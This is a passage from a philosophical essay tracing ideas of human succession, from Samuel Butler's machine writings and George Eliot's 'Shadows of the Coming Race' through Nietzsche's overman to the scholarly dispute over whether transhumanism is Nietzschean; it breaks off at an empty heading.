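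Butler had meanwhile published a reply to himself, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which he sent from England and The Press printed on 29 July 1865. It rejects the view of "a previous correspondent" that machines are creatures that will triumph over us, and argues that they are limbs we keep outside our bodies. In his account, an ape that learned to carry a stick had lengthened its arm. Over millions of years the stick helped apes to stand upright, the free hand gave the mind more to examine, and the better mind made better sticks. Humans became "machinate" mammals, who advance mainly by adding such limbs to themselves. He described an umbrella as an organ for wet weather and a train as a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people may own at once.

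On this account, we and our tools change together, so machines are not a separate group that could replace us. Bees, by contrast, have a high civilisation but never learned to add tools to their bodies as extra limbs, so they seem to stay the same from one century to the next.

Butler reasoned that if possessions are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor and are more highly organised, and he joked that this made the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. But he added that a man who commands a thousand horsepower is not *better* than a man who commands one, only more highly organised. Spencer had blurred this distinction between "higher" and "better".

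The Erewhonian who defends machines in the novel repeats most of this and adds the worry that machines might make people's powers so equal that the physically weak would no longer fail in competition, and the human body would dwindle into a rudimentary organ, like the bump on the pipe. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal returned to the long partnership of humans and machines. Such a change might end in something we would hesitate to call human, but it would come about through the human line, without another kind of being pushing humans aside.

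### Where the argument is weak

Butler's picture of people as livestock fits badly with his own account of selection. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, then the machines are in the position of livestock. Farmers have bred sheep for usefulness for thousands of years, and the sheep have become woollier but have not challenged the farmers. Butler's argument needs a further explanation of why the same kind of selection would make machines the masters of people.

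The best explanation of how machines could come to need us less is that buyers will pay for machines that need less attention. The Erewhonian author lists engines that oil themselves, signal what they need to their attendants and adjust their own speed, all improvements that save somebody trouble. Together with people's growing dependence on steam, this gives a fairly plausible route to machines that need us less while we need them more. It doesn't give the machines purposes of their own, since an engine that oils itself still serves its owner's purposes. Butler could answer that a parasite can ruin its host without having any purposes. That seems right, but then "supremacy" means only that people spend their lives tending machines, and the argument no longer supports the 1863 letter's picture of machines as serene rulers.

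Reproduction by groups is a stronger idea than it first appears, because designs can descend and compete even if machines have no offspring. Natural selection requires that offspring resemble their parents, and a lathe that cuts parts for a loom has no offspring in that sense. But people copy the design of one loom to make the next, change it, and abandon the worse designs. The pipe supports this version of the idea, because a useless bump is evidence of copying whether or not the thing copied was alive. As long as people do the copying, they can also stop, though they would lose something by it. Butler knew this, since Cellarius concedes that until machines have reproductive organs of their own, they depend entirely on us for the continuance of their species.

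Because engineers improve machines on purpose, machines evolve more in Lamarck's way than in Darwin's, and the rapid progress that impressed Butler comes from people and machines together. For progress to continue at the present rate for another twenty million years, something would have to keep supplying the effort.

Butler also argues from likeness. Kerrigan describes his method as reclassification, in which he changes what a thing seems to be by describing it in the terms of another. He calls a watch a "little animal", and he claims that we betray our recognition of machines as living when we speak of "feeding" them, but we also speak of feeding a fire, which is not alive. *Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the Machines'* warns that analogy is seductive and can draw attention away from what matters. Here it draws attention away from causes. Two things may look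 alike for different reasons, and the difference determines what each will do next. Butler's mollusc argument is a partial exception, because it needs only the fact that consciousness once arose where there had been none. That fact would stand even if machines and molluscs had nothing else in common.

### What Butler meant

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. This upset Butler, who explained himself in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, a bishop who defended Christianity by arguing from likenesses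 between nature and religious doctrine. The mollusc argument has much the same form as the bishop's suggestion that since grubs turn into flies, we might also survive a great change at death.

Butler said nearly the same thing publicly in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*. He denied wanting to laugh at Darwin and called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but did not name the book he was aiming at. On 30 May he had assured Darwin that this preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

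Butler had a motive for saying so, since he admired Darwin and had just been his guest. But he told a similar story in 1880, when he had quarrelled with Darwin and no longer had reason to flatter him. Kerrigan quotes these recollections, in which Butler says he found plenty of amusement in the idea of living machines but believed more in the idea of machines as limbs. Butler also says he began with a real question, whether life might be no more than very intricate mechanism, and that one must start with a hypothesis, "no matter how much one distrusts it". Kerrigan concludes that the 1863 letter was a light-hearted thought experiment about the boundary between living and non-living things, and that the bishop became its target only when Butler needed material for a satire.

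That reading accounts for most of the evidence, though it is hard to square with Butler's assurance to Darwin that he had begun "without a particle of serious meaning". His memory was also imperfect. He recalled publishing the piece on limbs within days or weeks of the first letter, but the one that survives came out two years later. Still, nothing he wrote as himself suggests that he expected machines to replace us, wanted them to, or seriously proposed to smash them. This makes Cellarius, rather than Butler himself, a precursor of successionism. Later readers, including the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, found the argument in print and could use it whatever Butler had meant by it.

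In *Life and Habit*, published late in 1877, and three further books, Butler sincerely argued that heredity is a kind of memory, a view that led him away from Darwin. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, explains the reasoning through Butler's example of a pianist who has practised so much that he can play a fugue while holding a conversation, without noticing the separate notes. Butler reasoned that an embryo builds its lungs just as smoothly and unconsciously, so it too must have practised, and could only have done so in the persons of its ancestors. He held that creatures vary because they feel needs and try to meet them, and that their descendants remember the results. He called this evolution by "cunning" and accused Darwin of leaving everything to "luck", which he thought could never keep change going in one direction for long enough.

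The theory hasn't survived. Even in Butler's lifetime the German biologist August Weismann argued that the cells that produce the next generation separate from the rest of the body very early, so what a parent learns has no obvious way to reach them. The theory also reversed the comparison in Butler's 1863 letter, which had described machines as though they evolved like animals. Butler now described animals as though they evolved like machines, with the unborn child making its limbs as deliberately as a craftsman makes a tool. He was entirely serious this time, but a zoologist friend reported that professional biologists took the book for "a gigantic joke".

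### Marshall's machine and Eliot's silent planet

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. He wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could imitate. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, his imaginary device had sensors, limbs and a brain made of wheels, and it learned by association. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a loose band, which tightened with each repetition until turning one wheel would turn the other. A second set of wheels let the machine work through events before they happened.

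Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation". This repairs the weakest part of Butler's argument, because Marshall's machines breed, vary by chance and are selected by their ability to keep themselves going, without any buyer. He even thought that they might evolve sympathy and a moral character. But his subject was psychology, and he held that mechanism alone did not explain self-consciousness. He made no forecast about humanity's future, and since his paper remained unpublished until 1994, hardly anyone outside the club could have learned from it.

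In George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator argues with an optimistic friend named Trost about machines that will one day supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The machines first put the less skilled out of work and then the most gifted, while human bodies grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from disuse. Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it quite possible that she hadn't, because she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. This evidence doesn't establish that she borrowed from Butler, though his book was well enough known that she could easily have done so.

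Butler's author argues that machines may become conscious. Eliot's narrator supposes that they won't, and that they will work better without consciousness, which may be an "idle parasite" on what they do. After humanity dies out, the planet fills with beings that carry out operations as intricate as language while feeling nothing. Eliot wrote that there may be "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody to enjoy even the silence.

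## Nietzsche's overman

Four years after George Eliot imagined her silent planet, the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) published the first part of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, about a prophet's travels and speeches. Its opening pages contain the most famous statement that humanity is only a stage on the way to something else, which Nietzsche called the *Übermensch*. Older English translations use "superman". Adrian Del Caro, a more recent translator, prefers "overman", partly because "superman" now suggests comic books and the German is full of puns on "over" and "under".

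### The rope and the last man

After ten years alone on a mountain, Zarathustra comes down to a town where a crowd is waiting for a tightrope walker, and tells the people that he will teach them the overman. He says that all creatures so far have created something beyond themselves, and asks the people what they have done to overcome the human being. An ape is a laughing stock or an embarrassment to a human, he says, and a human will be the same to the overman. He then compares humanity to the tightrope: "Mankind is a rope fastened between animal and overman – a rope over an abyss." He adds that the great thing about people is that they are a bridge and not a purpose.

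The crowd takes Zarathustra's speech for an introduction to the tightrope walker's act. So he tries to shame his listeners by describing the overman's opposite, the last man. Last men have left the regions where life is hard. They work for amusement, make up their quarrels quickly to avoid upsetting their stomachs, and believe that they have invented happiness. Nobody is rich or poor, nobody wants to rule or obey, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. They are "last" because they no longer want anything beyond themselves, but Zarathustra says that their kind is as hard to exterminate as the flea beetle and lives longest. The crowd shouts that he can keep his overman and turn them into last men.

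The crowd is easy to sympathise with, since the last men have abolished poverty and a good deal of misery. Nietzsche objects that people who can't despise anything in themselves have no reason to become better. He feared that humanity would go on for ever in comfort, whereas most people who worry about its future fear that it will end.

In *Zarathustra's Prologue*, when the tightrope walker reaches the middle of the rope, a jester runs out behind him, abuses him for blocking the way of someone better, and leaps over him. The walker loses his balance and falls. Zarathustra kneels beside him as he dies and tells him that there is nothing contemptible in having made danger his calling. In a later chapter, *Old and New Tables*, Zarathustra says that there are many ways of overcoming man, but only a buffoon thinks that man can be "overleapt". If this also applies to the prologue, the jester, who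 gets past a slower performer by jumping over him, is not a model for the overman.

### Creating values

Zarathustra also announces that God is dead. Nietzsche meant that the Christian God had lost his hold on educated Europeans, and that most of them had not noticed what else they would have to give up. In *Twilight of the Idols*, written in 1888, he gives the example of George Eliot, who had dropped the faith and kept the morality. He argued that Christianity is a connected system. It assumes that people cannot know good and evil for themselves and must rely on God, so its commandments lose their authority if there is no God. But this argument works only against people whose reasons for being kind were religious. Eliot could have answered that suffering is bad for whoever suffers it, whether or not God exists.

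Nietzsche concluded that people would have to create new values. According to *Old and New Tables*, nobody yet knows what is good and bad except the person who creates, because he gives the earth its meaning and its future. In *In the Happy Isles*, Zarathustra says that people used to say "God" when they looked out over distant seas, and that he has taught them to say "overman" instead. He tells his listeners that they could not create a god but could well create the overman, or at least become his forefathers.

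They would do this by self-overcoming, which *Self-Surpassing* describes in most detail. Zarathustra observes that every living thing obeys something, and that whatever cannot obey itself takes orders from others. Commanding oneself is harder than obeying, because one has to be both the judge and the victim of one's own law. Life then tells him her secret: "I am that which must ever surpass itself." She explains this by the will to power, Nietzsche's name for a drive to grow and to master, for which living things will risk their lives. She must soon oppose whatever she creates, however much she loves it. For a person, this means mastering one's impulses well enough to live by one's own rule, and breaking that rule after outgrowing it. The process never ends, so an overman who stopped to enjoy his own perfection would no longer be an overman.

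Eternal recurrence is the thought that everything that happens will happen again, in the same order, without end. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche imagined a demon telling the reader this, and asked whether the reader would curse or bless the demon. The thought tests how fully someone accepts life, even if the universe runs only once. A person who values life only for what it will lead to would fail, because on this view it leads back to the beginning. To pass, a person must meet the standard of greatness in Nietzsche's autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, which is to want nothing to be different, in the past, in the future or in all eternity, as the overman could.

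The test also poses a problem for any story in which a successor makes up for its ancestors' failings by replacing them. If everything returns, the last man returns too. Zarathustra falls ill when he realises this.

### A species, a human type or an ideal

In the prologue, Zarathustra tells the crowd that they have made their way from worm to human and were once apes. The overman seems to be the next step in this series, which makes the passage sound like a forecast about species. In *The Bestowing Virtue* he says that our way leads upwards "from genera on to super-genera", but he adds almost at once that such talk of rising is a simile. Later in the chapter, he asks for a virtue that gives the earth a "human meaning".

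Crooked Timber's *The Stuff Nietzsche Said* (2015) quotes stronger evidence from a late notebook entry. Nietzsche predicts that society will use people ever more economically, binding them into a "machinery" of interests and making them adaptable, modest and content. He wants an opposing movement that would produce "a stronger species, a higher type" that arises and lives under different conditions from the average man. He writes that "superman" is his metaphor for this type. He never published the entry. After his mental collapse, editors included it in *The Will to Power*, which they assembled from his notes, so it shows what he was trying out and perhaps not what he had decided.

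Nietzsche's position is fairly clear from *The Antichrist*, another book of 1888. In section 3 he writes that his problem is what type of man people should breed and will as the most valuable, not what should replace mankind in the order of living creatures. He says the most valuable type has often existed, but only as a happy accident. In section 4 he calls progress "merely a modern idea, which is to say, a false idea", and ranks the European of his day far below the European of the Renaissance. He adds that higher types have appeared in many places and cultures, and that each was "a sort of superman" compared with mankind as a whole.

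In section 3 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche also remarks that "man is an end", which seems to contradict Zarathustra's claim that man is a bridge and not an end. The apparent contradiction arises because English uses "end" for two different German words. Zarathustra denies that man is a *Zweck*, a purpose, while *The Antichrist* calls him an *Ende*, a stopping point. Nietzsche could consistently hold that, for his purposes, the series of species stops with humans and that humans still have something to aim at.

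In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche complained that readers had misunderstood the word "overman". He used it for a type of man who has turned out supremely well, in contrast to modern men, good men and Christians. Some readers had taken it for an idealist's dream, half saint and half genius, though he had told one of them to look for the overman in Cesare Borgia, the ruthless Renaissance commander, sooner than in Parsifal, the pure knight of Wagner's opera. He called others "learned cattle" for suspecting him of Darwinism. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, also denied in her introduction to *Thus Spake Zarathustra* that he meant a new species in Darwin's sense, but her denial adds little support because she falsified some of his letters.

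Nietzsche himself thus supports the human-type reading, but it does not fit everything he wrote. Zarathustra says that there has never yet been an overman, whereas *The Antichrist* says that something like one has appeared often. The difference shrinks if the overman is a standard that a few people have approached and nobody has met. That makes him an ideal in the sense of a goal that people set themselves, though a much less saintly one than the readers Nietzsche mocked had in mind. It also explains why Nietzsche describes the overman's effect on those who hope for him but says so little about what the overman would do. Nietzsche was writing in 1888 about a book from 1883, however, and may have made his earlier meaning clearer than it was. A reader of the prologue alone could reasonably expect the overman to be a new species.

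### Darwin and breeding

Nietzsche seems to have read hardly anything by Darwin himself. In "Anti-Darwin", a passage in *Twilight of the Idols*, he argues that abundance is the rule in nature and the struggle for life is the exception, and that where creatures do struggle, they struggle for power. He adds that the outcome is the opposite of what Darwin's school wants. Species do not grow more perfect, because the weak keep defeating the strong. The weak are more numerous and also cleverer, since only those who need intelligence acquire it. In one English version of *The Twilight of the Idols*, the struggle ends "to the advantage of the strong", which reverses his argument and contradicts the sentences that follow.

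Darwin could have accepted most of this. If a timid majority leaves more offspring than a bold minority, then the timid are fitter in his sense, and he never claimed that the fitter would be admirable. The passage does undermine Spencer's belief that whatever evolution produces is an improvement, and T. H. Huxley made much the same point five years later with his example of lichens. But Huxley wanted society to fit as many people as possible to survive, while Nietzsche wrote in *The Antichrist* that pity "thwarts the whole law of evolution" by preserving people who are ripe for destruction.

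That sentence is difficult to reconcile with "Anti-Darwin", which he wrote in the same year. If selection already favours the weak, pity cannot be thwarting it. Perhaps he thought of pity as one of the clever devices by which the weak win, but then pity is part of selection. In either case he was judging the winners by a standard that did not come from biology.

Scholars disagree about how deep Nietzsche's quarrel with Darwin went. Stegmaier, in *Darwin, Darwinismus, Nietzsche*, argues that Nietzsche accepted the scientific principles of Darwin's theory and objected only where "Darwinism" seemed to turn them into a morality. John Richardson's *Nietzsche's New Darwinism* (2004) finds the idea of selection throughout Nietzsche's thought. On Richardson's reading, Nietzsche explained our drives by natural selection and many of our values by a similar process among customs, and he thought that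 we gain freedom by learning what our values were selected for. Dirk Johnson, in *Nietzsche's Anti-Darwinism* (2010), argues that Nietzsche's hostility to Darwin was genuine and became central to his late books.

Gregory Moore's *Nietzsche, Biology and Metaphor* (2002) helps to explain why both sides can find so much evidence. Moore shows that Nietzsche took a good deal from biologists who revised or opposed Darwin. Wilhelm Roux described a struggle among the parts of a single body, and William Rolph held that organisms strive to take in far more than they need to survive. The will to power resembles Rolph's theory more than Darwin's. Nietzsche could therefore write constantly about growth, decay and breeding and still sincerely deny being a Darwinist.

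Nietzsche's remarks on breeding are harder to excuse than his biology. The German verb *züchten* can also mean cultivating by training, and some passages are ambiguous. *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), for example, treats the shaping of man as work for artists, which might mean education. *Twilight of the Idols* contrasts priests, who "tame" people by making them sick and weak, with the Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code that Nietzsche describes as an attempt to breed four castes. He calls Manu's world healthier than that of the New Testament. He then lists the code's rules for outcastes, who could drink only from swamps and animals' hoofprints, and concludes that breeders and tamers have used equally immoral means.

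In the section of *Twilight of the Idols* called "A moral for doctors", Nietzsche wants physicians to suppress "degenerate life", and he mentions the right to procreate. *The Antichrist* says that the weak shall perish and that one should help them to it. These sentences are about real births and deaths, and the eugenicists who later quoted Nietzsche had real passages to cite. Still, breeding a type, as dog breeders do, is different from producing a new species.

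### An intelligent machine with nothing to overcome

A machine that surpassed every human in intelligence but felt no need to overcome itself could not be an overman, because it would lack the one thing that defines the overman. Its intelligence would count for little by Nietzsche's standards. He thought that the weak have more intelligence than the strong, and by intelligence he meant such things as caution, patience, deception and self-control. The last men are also clever and know everything that has ever happened.

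A machine that feels no need because it has satisfied all its wants would be a last man of extraordinary ability. A machine with no wants or feelings, like those Eliot imagined, would be neither a last man nor an overman. Zarathustra despises the last man because he comes from people who could long for something and has lost that ability, a reproach that doesn't apply to a machine that could never long for anything.

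Nietzsche's creator has to break values that he loves. A machine that redesigned itself every week, becoming more intelligent each time, would therefore not be overcoming itself if every version pursued the same goal. It would be like a student who finds faster ways to pass the same examination without questioning the examination.

A machine that came to despise its own goals and gave them up to its own detriment would be much harder to exclude as an overman. The best reason to exclude it would be that it has no living body. Zarathustra begs his listeners to remain faithful to the earth and asks rhetorically whether he is telling them to become ghosts. *The Antichrist* says that "pure spirit", without nerves and senses, is pure stupidity. But the same section praises Descartes for daring to call animals machines, and says that we understand man only so far as we regard him as a machine too.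 Nietzsche objected to minds without bodies, not to mechanism as such. A machine with a body that it could feel, risk and lose might therefore qualify, although he never considered one.

### Which claims he held

Nietzsche held two of the four claims, ranking and welcome, but he applied them to a kind of human being. *The Antichrist* sets aside the question of replacement, and even in the notebook entry the higher type grows out of a mass of ordinary people who continue to exist. The "machinery" in that entry is made up of people, and the overman is meant to counteract it.

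Nietzsche's ranking is emphatic, but its criteria are self-command, courage and the ability to affirm life. *The Antichrist* defines good as whatever increases "the feeling of power, the will to power, power itself, in man". A successionist could quote this definition to argue that powerful machines must be very good, but would have to drop the words "in man". The successionist would also have to ignore Nietzsche's account of happiness as the feeling that one is overcoming resistance, which a machine without feelings could not have.

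Zarathustra loves people who want their own "going under" so that the overman may live. The German word, *untergehen*, means to perish, but it is also the ordinary word for the setting of the sun, and Zarathustra uses it for his own walk down to the town. He is asking people to devote themselves to something greater, and some of them will die of it, but he does not ask mankind to die out.

Zarathustra also does not tell the crowd that the overman is inevitable, whereas Sutton says that AI is. "Let your will say: the overman shall be the meaning of the earth!" is an appeal, which people can refuse, as the crowd does. Zarathustra calls himself a herald of the overman, but he also warns that a time is coming when people will stop longing for anything beyond the human.

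## The dispute over whether transhumanism is Nietzschean

Many readers see transhumanists as Nietzsche's heirs because his Zarathustra also wanted people to overcome the human being. But Nietzsche wrote nothing about using technology to change people, as transhumanists want to do. Philosophers have argued about the connection since 2005, and they often mix three questions: how alike the ideas are, whether Nietzsche influenced the founders of transhumanism, and whether he would have approved of it.

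### Bostrom's denial and Sorgner's reply

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) devoted only a few sentences to Nietzsche. Bostrom wrote that Nietzsche had in mind "a kind of soaring personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals", not technological transformation. He admitted some "surface-level similarities" but traced transhumanism to the Enlightenment, citing its emphasis on individual liberty and concern for the welfare of all sentient beings. He thought transhumanism probably had at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill, the English liberal who judged actions by their effects on general happiness.

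Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, answered that the likeness is fundamental. (He translates *Übermensch* as "overhuman" because the German word covers both sexes.) He argued that Nietzsche and the transhumanists both deny that human nature is fixed and expect values to change. In his account, both respect science and criticism and want to revise the morality that Europe inherited from Christianity. They admire the many-sided genius of the Renaissance, accept that people differ in what would perfect them, and want people to enhance themselves. They also look forward to a being above present humanity.

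Mill would pass most of these tests too. He thought people could greatly improve their characters, wanted them to question inherited morals, and argued in *On Liberty* that different people need different ways of life. Of the items on the list, only the idea of a being above humanity clearly fits Nietzsche better than Mill.

Sorgner concluded that the overman resembles the posthuman of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary but not Bostrom's. Esfandiary described "transhumans" as a link between present people and a new species. Bostrom's posthuman has at least one central capacity, such as memory or length of healthy life, far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. A person alive today might become one and still be the same person. On Sorgner's reading of Nietzsche, "higher humans" such as Goethe develop exceptional abilities but normally can't pass them on. If there are enough such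 people, and if some further conditions that Nietzsche never spelled out are met, several couples will give birth to a new species at about the same time.

So even by Sorgner's account, the likeness fails for Bostrom's own kind of transhumanism. The likeness also requires the overman to be a species, although *The Antichrist* is strong evidence that he is not. Sorgner's later book *On Transhumanism* defends only a "weak Nietzschean transhumanism", a phrase Knoll quotes in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*.

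### Who took what from Nietzsche

Russell Blackford (2010), the editor of the journal that published Sorgner, pointed out in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms* that Sorgner had left open whether Nietzsche had influenced transhumanism. Max More had co-founded extropianism, the first large transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s. His 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy" gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense, though he learned only later that the biologist Julian Huxley had used it before him. More (2010) answered the question of influence in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, where he wrote that Nietzsche's ideas had influenced his own thinking and, through it, transhumanism's founding texts.

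People's memories of what influenced them are often unreliable, but More's early writings support his account. In the 1990 essay he quotes Zarathustra's question about what his listeners have done to overcome man, and agrees with Nietzsche that nihilism, the collapse of all values, is only a transitional stage. He opened a 1994 conference talk with Nietzsche's remark that real courage is attacking one's own convictions. The historian Elise Bohan, in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism: Much Ado About Nothing?*, also finds echoes of Nietzsche in the extropians' style. More ended the 1990 essay by calling for "no more gods, no more faith, no more timid holding back", and the initials of his principles spelled BEST DO IT.

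Bohan considers this the only direct line of influence that anyone has firmly established. Carollo (2022), in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism: A Reassessment*, adds Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Ettinger's *Man into Superman* (1972) credits Nietzsche with popularising the word "superman". Ettinger therefore also owes something to Nietzsche, though less than More does.

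Carollo also makes a much broader claim, that Nietzsche made redesigning human beings thinkable when he destroyed the belief in a fixed order of things. This is hard to test because Darwin had already given people a strong reason to doubt that species are fixed, and Bostrom credits the *Origin* with making present humanity look like an early phase. Nobody has shown what Nietzsche contributed to the thinking of transhumanists who, unlike More, never mention him.

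Transhumanists may have a motive for not mentioning Nietzsche. Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, suspected that Bostrom's real reason for disowning Nietzsche was Nietzsche's association with the Nazis. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already used that association against supporters of genetic enhancement. If Sorgner is right, Bostrom's denial is weaker evidence against Nietzsche's influence than it looks, but a motive for hiding that influence doesn't show that it existed.

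Bohan concludes that Nietzsche was a proto-transhumanist only "in a very limited way". She found at least eighteen articles and chapters on the subject, but no passage in any of them where Nietzsche clearly recommends using technology to overcome human limits. She considers this decisive because she distinguishes transhumanism from ordinary humanism by its use of technology. Someone who defines transhumanism by its goal could disagree, but would have to show that Nietzsche shared that goal.

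### Improvement and the last man

Michael Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, argued that transhumanism is not Nietzschean. Transhumanists want to improve people in order to improve the world, whereas Nietzsche called Mill a blockhead for such hopes and wrote in *Ecce Homo* that improving humanity was the last thing he would promise. Transhumanists also keep most ordinary values, including health, happiness, long life and close relationships. Nietzsche wanted to overturn accepted values, and expected good and just people to call his overman a devil.

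Sorgner agreed that Nietzsche attacked the ideal of a long, healthy and happy life, which Nietzsche attributed to the last man. But Sorgner denied that transhumanists want only such a life. Bostrom also admires the well-rounded Renaissance personality, and people who want to become like that have to keep working on themselves, much as Nietzsche demanded.

This answers Hauskeller in Bostrom's case. It is less convincing for David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom and regards lifelong well-being as a basic human right. Someone whose engineered brain kept him content whatever he did might never feel a need to overcome himself.

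Sorgner also rejects much of what Nietzsche wanted. Nietzsche associated the last man with a culture that lacks binding ethical guidelines, and he hoped to get beyond it. Sorgner sees good reasons to accept that condition because he fears the paternalism that might replace it. He finds Nietzsche's political vision unappealing because a small class would create culture while everyone else looked after practical needs. He warns that a transhumanism with too few limits on the market could produce a similar division between the genetically enhanced and the rest.

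The debate continued in 2011 in The Agonist, a journal of Nietzsche studies, where Babette Babich argued, in Carollo's summary, that transhumanists want to enhance the human being, whereas Nietzsche wanted to overcome it altogether. Carollo replies that the more radical transhumanists also want to overcome it, and quotes More's hope that we might become "something no longer accurately described as human". That is a fair reply, but wanting to leave humanity behind is not enough to make someone a Nietzschean, because it also matters what they want to become.

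Joshua Merlo (2019), in *Zarathustra and Transhumanism*, objected that transhumanists share a list of values, such as reason and open discussion, whereas each overman creates his own. Merlo added that since no overman exists yet, no value anyone now holds can be of the right kind. This argument is too broad, because it would also exclude courage and faithfulness to the earth, which Zarathustra recommends to all his followers.

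### Bodies and death

Some transhumanists hope to live on by copying their minds into computers. Hauskeller took this to mean that they value the mind and think the organic body replaceable, while Zarathustra teaches that a person is entirely body. Sorgner answered that Nietzsche valued reason too, as a tool that evolved because it helps us live, and that most transhumanists likewise see the mind as part of nature. But someone can believe that the mind is natural and still want to move it to a computer, so his answer doesn't address the objection to uploading. Merlo repeated Hauskeller's objection nine years later. It is a good objection to uploading, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants sharper eyes or a stronger heart.

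Hauskeller quoted Nietzsche's description of personal immortality as a "big lie". Sorgner replied that Nietzsche was attacking only the Christian afterlife, that eternal recurrence is a kind of immortality within this world, and that most transhumanists want longer lives but do not expect endless ones. But Hauskeller had also cited Nietzsche's complaint that Christianity promised immortality to "every Peter and Paul", including people he thought had done nothing to deserve it. Nietzsche could have made the same complaint about a drug that extended everyone's life.

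Merlo's evidence is Zarathustra's instruction to die at the right time. Merlo thinks people who cling to life hold back the future, so nobody can both seek immortality and overcome himself. But a person who didn't age could still choose to die, and would have more freedom than we do to choose when. The passage is an objection to people who would never be willing to die.

### An ideal that nobody reaches

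In *Nietzsche's overhuman is an ideal. Whereas posthumans will be real* (2010), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that the overman is a limit that human progress can never reach, whereas posthumans will exist. He recommended Thomas Hobbes as a more useful ancestor for transhumanists who worry that enhancement will create radical inequality, because Hobbes explained how a social contract could keep the peace.

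Hibbard relied on Nietzsche's remark that an "infinite distance" separates humans from the overman, and held that the overman is satisfied with life and needs no improvement. Sorgner replied that the distance is a metaphor, that nothing in Nietzsche makes an overman impossible, and that overmen seek new goals rather than satisfaction.

Sorgner is right about satisfaction, because self-overcoming has no final stage. But this makes the overman even less like Bostrom's posthuman. A woman who had lived for five hundred years in perfect health and no longer wanted anything would meet Bostrom's definition of a posthuman but be a last man by Nietzsche's standard.

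### Recurrence and suffering

Nietzsche linked the overman to eternal recurrence, but More rejected eternal recurrence as bizarre metaphysics that denies progress. Sorgner thought the two ideas could be separated, in which case the overman is simply a further step in evolution.

Paul Loeb, who like Sorgner reads the overman as a future species, objected in The Agonist that Nietzsche had conceived the overman and eternal recurrence as a pair. He argued that recurrence allows progress within each cycle, just as Sisyphus gets his stone to the top every time. If people create a higher species once, they will create it again in every cycle, but if time never repeats, that achievement will eventually vanish for good. On this view, More was wrong to see recurrence as incompatible with progress.

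Loeb is less successful in defending recurrence as a fact. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose's theory that one cosmic age follows another, but that theory doesn't require each age to repeat the last in every detail, as Nietzsche's does. Loeb also thinks that the wish to repeat one's life makes sense only if recurrence is true, because otherwise one would be wishing that life were different from how it is. But people can learn something about themselves by asking whether they would want to repeat their lives, even if they never will.

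In the most recent contribution, *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, Horvath and Lovász (2025) argue that Sorgner neglects *amor fati*, the love of fate, and that taking it seriously rules out a Nietzschean transhumanism. Nietzsche wanted to affirm life with all its suffering, whereas transhumanists want to remove suffering and redesign human beings. Hauskeller had similarly argued that the overman would accept everything happening again just as it did, while transhumanists pick out what they like and change the rest.

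If loving fate meant changing nothing, however, it would also rule out Nietzsche's own attempt to replace Europe's values. Horvath and Lovász themselves quote a passage of *Beyond Good and Evil* in which philosophers of the future are to breed and educate humanity and end the rule of chance. A more consistent reading is that Nietzsche wanted people not to resent life for being hard. He could then object to people who want new technology because they hate being human, but not to people who want it to attempt harder things. He would reject the hope of abolishing all suffering, but not every hope of enhancement.

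### Whether Nietzsche would have approved

Ilia Stambler, another of Sorgner's critics in 2010, thought that Nietzsche's disregard for technology and denial of scientific knowledge made it hard to accept him as a forerunner. Sorgner answered that Nietzsche had once wanted to study natural science in Paris to prove eternal recurrence. That shows respect for science, but gives little indication of whether he would have wanted scientists to alter people.

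Sorgner's main argument is that genetic enhancement resembles education, which Nietzsche expected to produce the overman. In both cases, Sorgner holds, parents shape a child who cannot yet decide. Habermas had objected that people can later undo their education but not their genes. Sorgner replied that gene therapy had slightly improved the sight of a young man with an inherited form of blindness, and that childhood events can leave incurable disorders. He concluded that Nietzsche would probably have welcomed technological means of producing the overman too.

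These examples are a good answer to Habermas, but they concern what parents may do to children. Nietzsche may have valued education because the pupil has to make an effort, which gene therapy does not require. Merlo similarly argues that self-overcoming comes from within, while a technological change comes from outside. This contrast is too sharp, since teachers also work from outside and a patient might need a lot of courage to choose a risky treatment. More says only that Nietzsche did not rule technology out, which is weak evidence because Nietzsche did not rule out most things he never discussed. Bohan is right that nobody can establish what Nietzsche would have thought.

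### From changing oneself to being replaced

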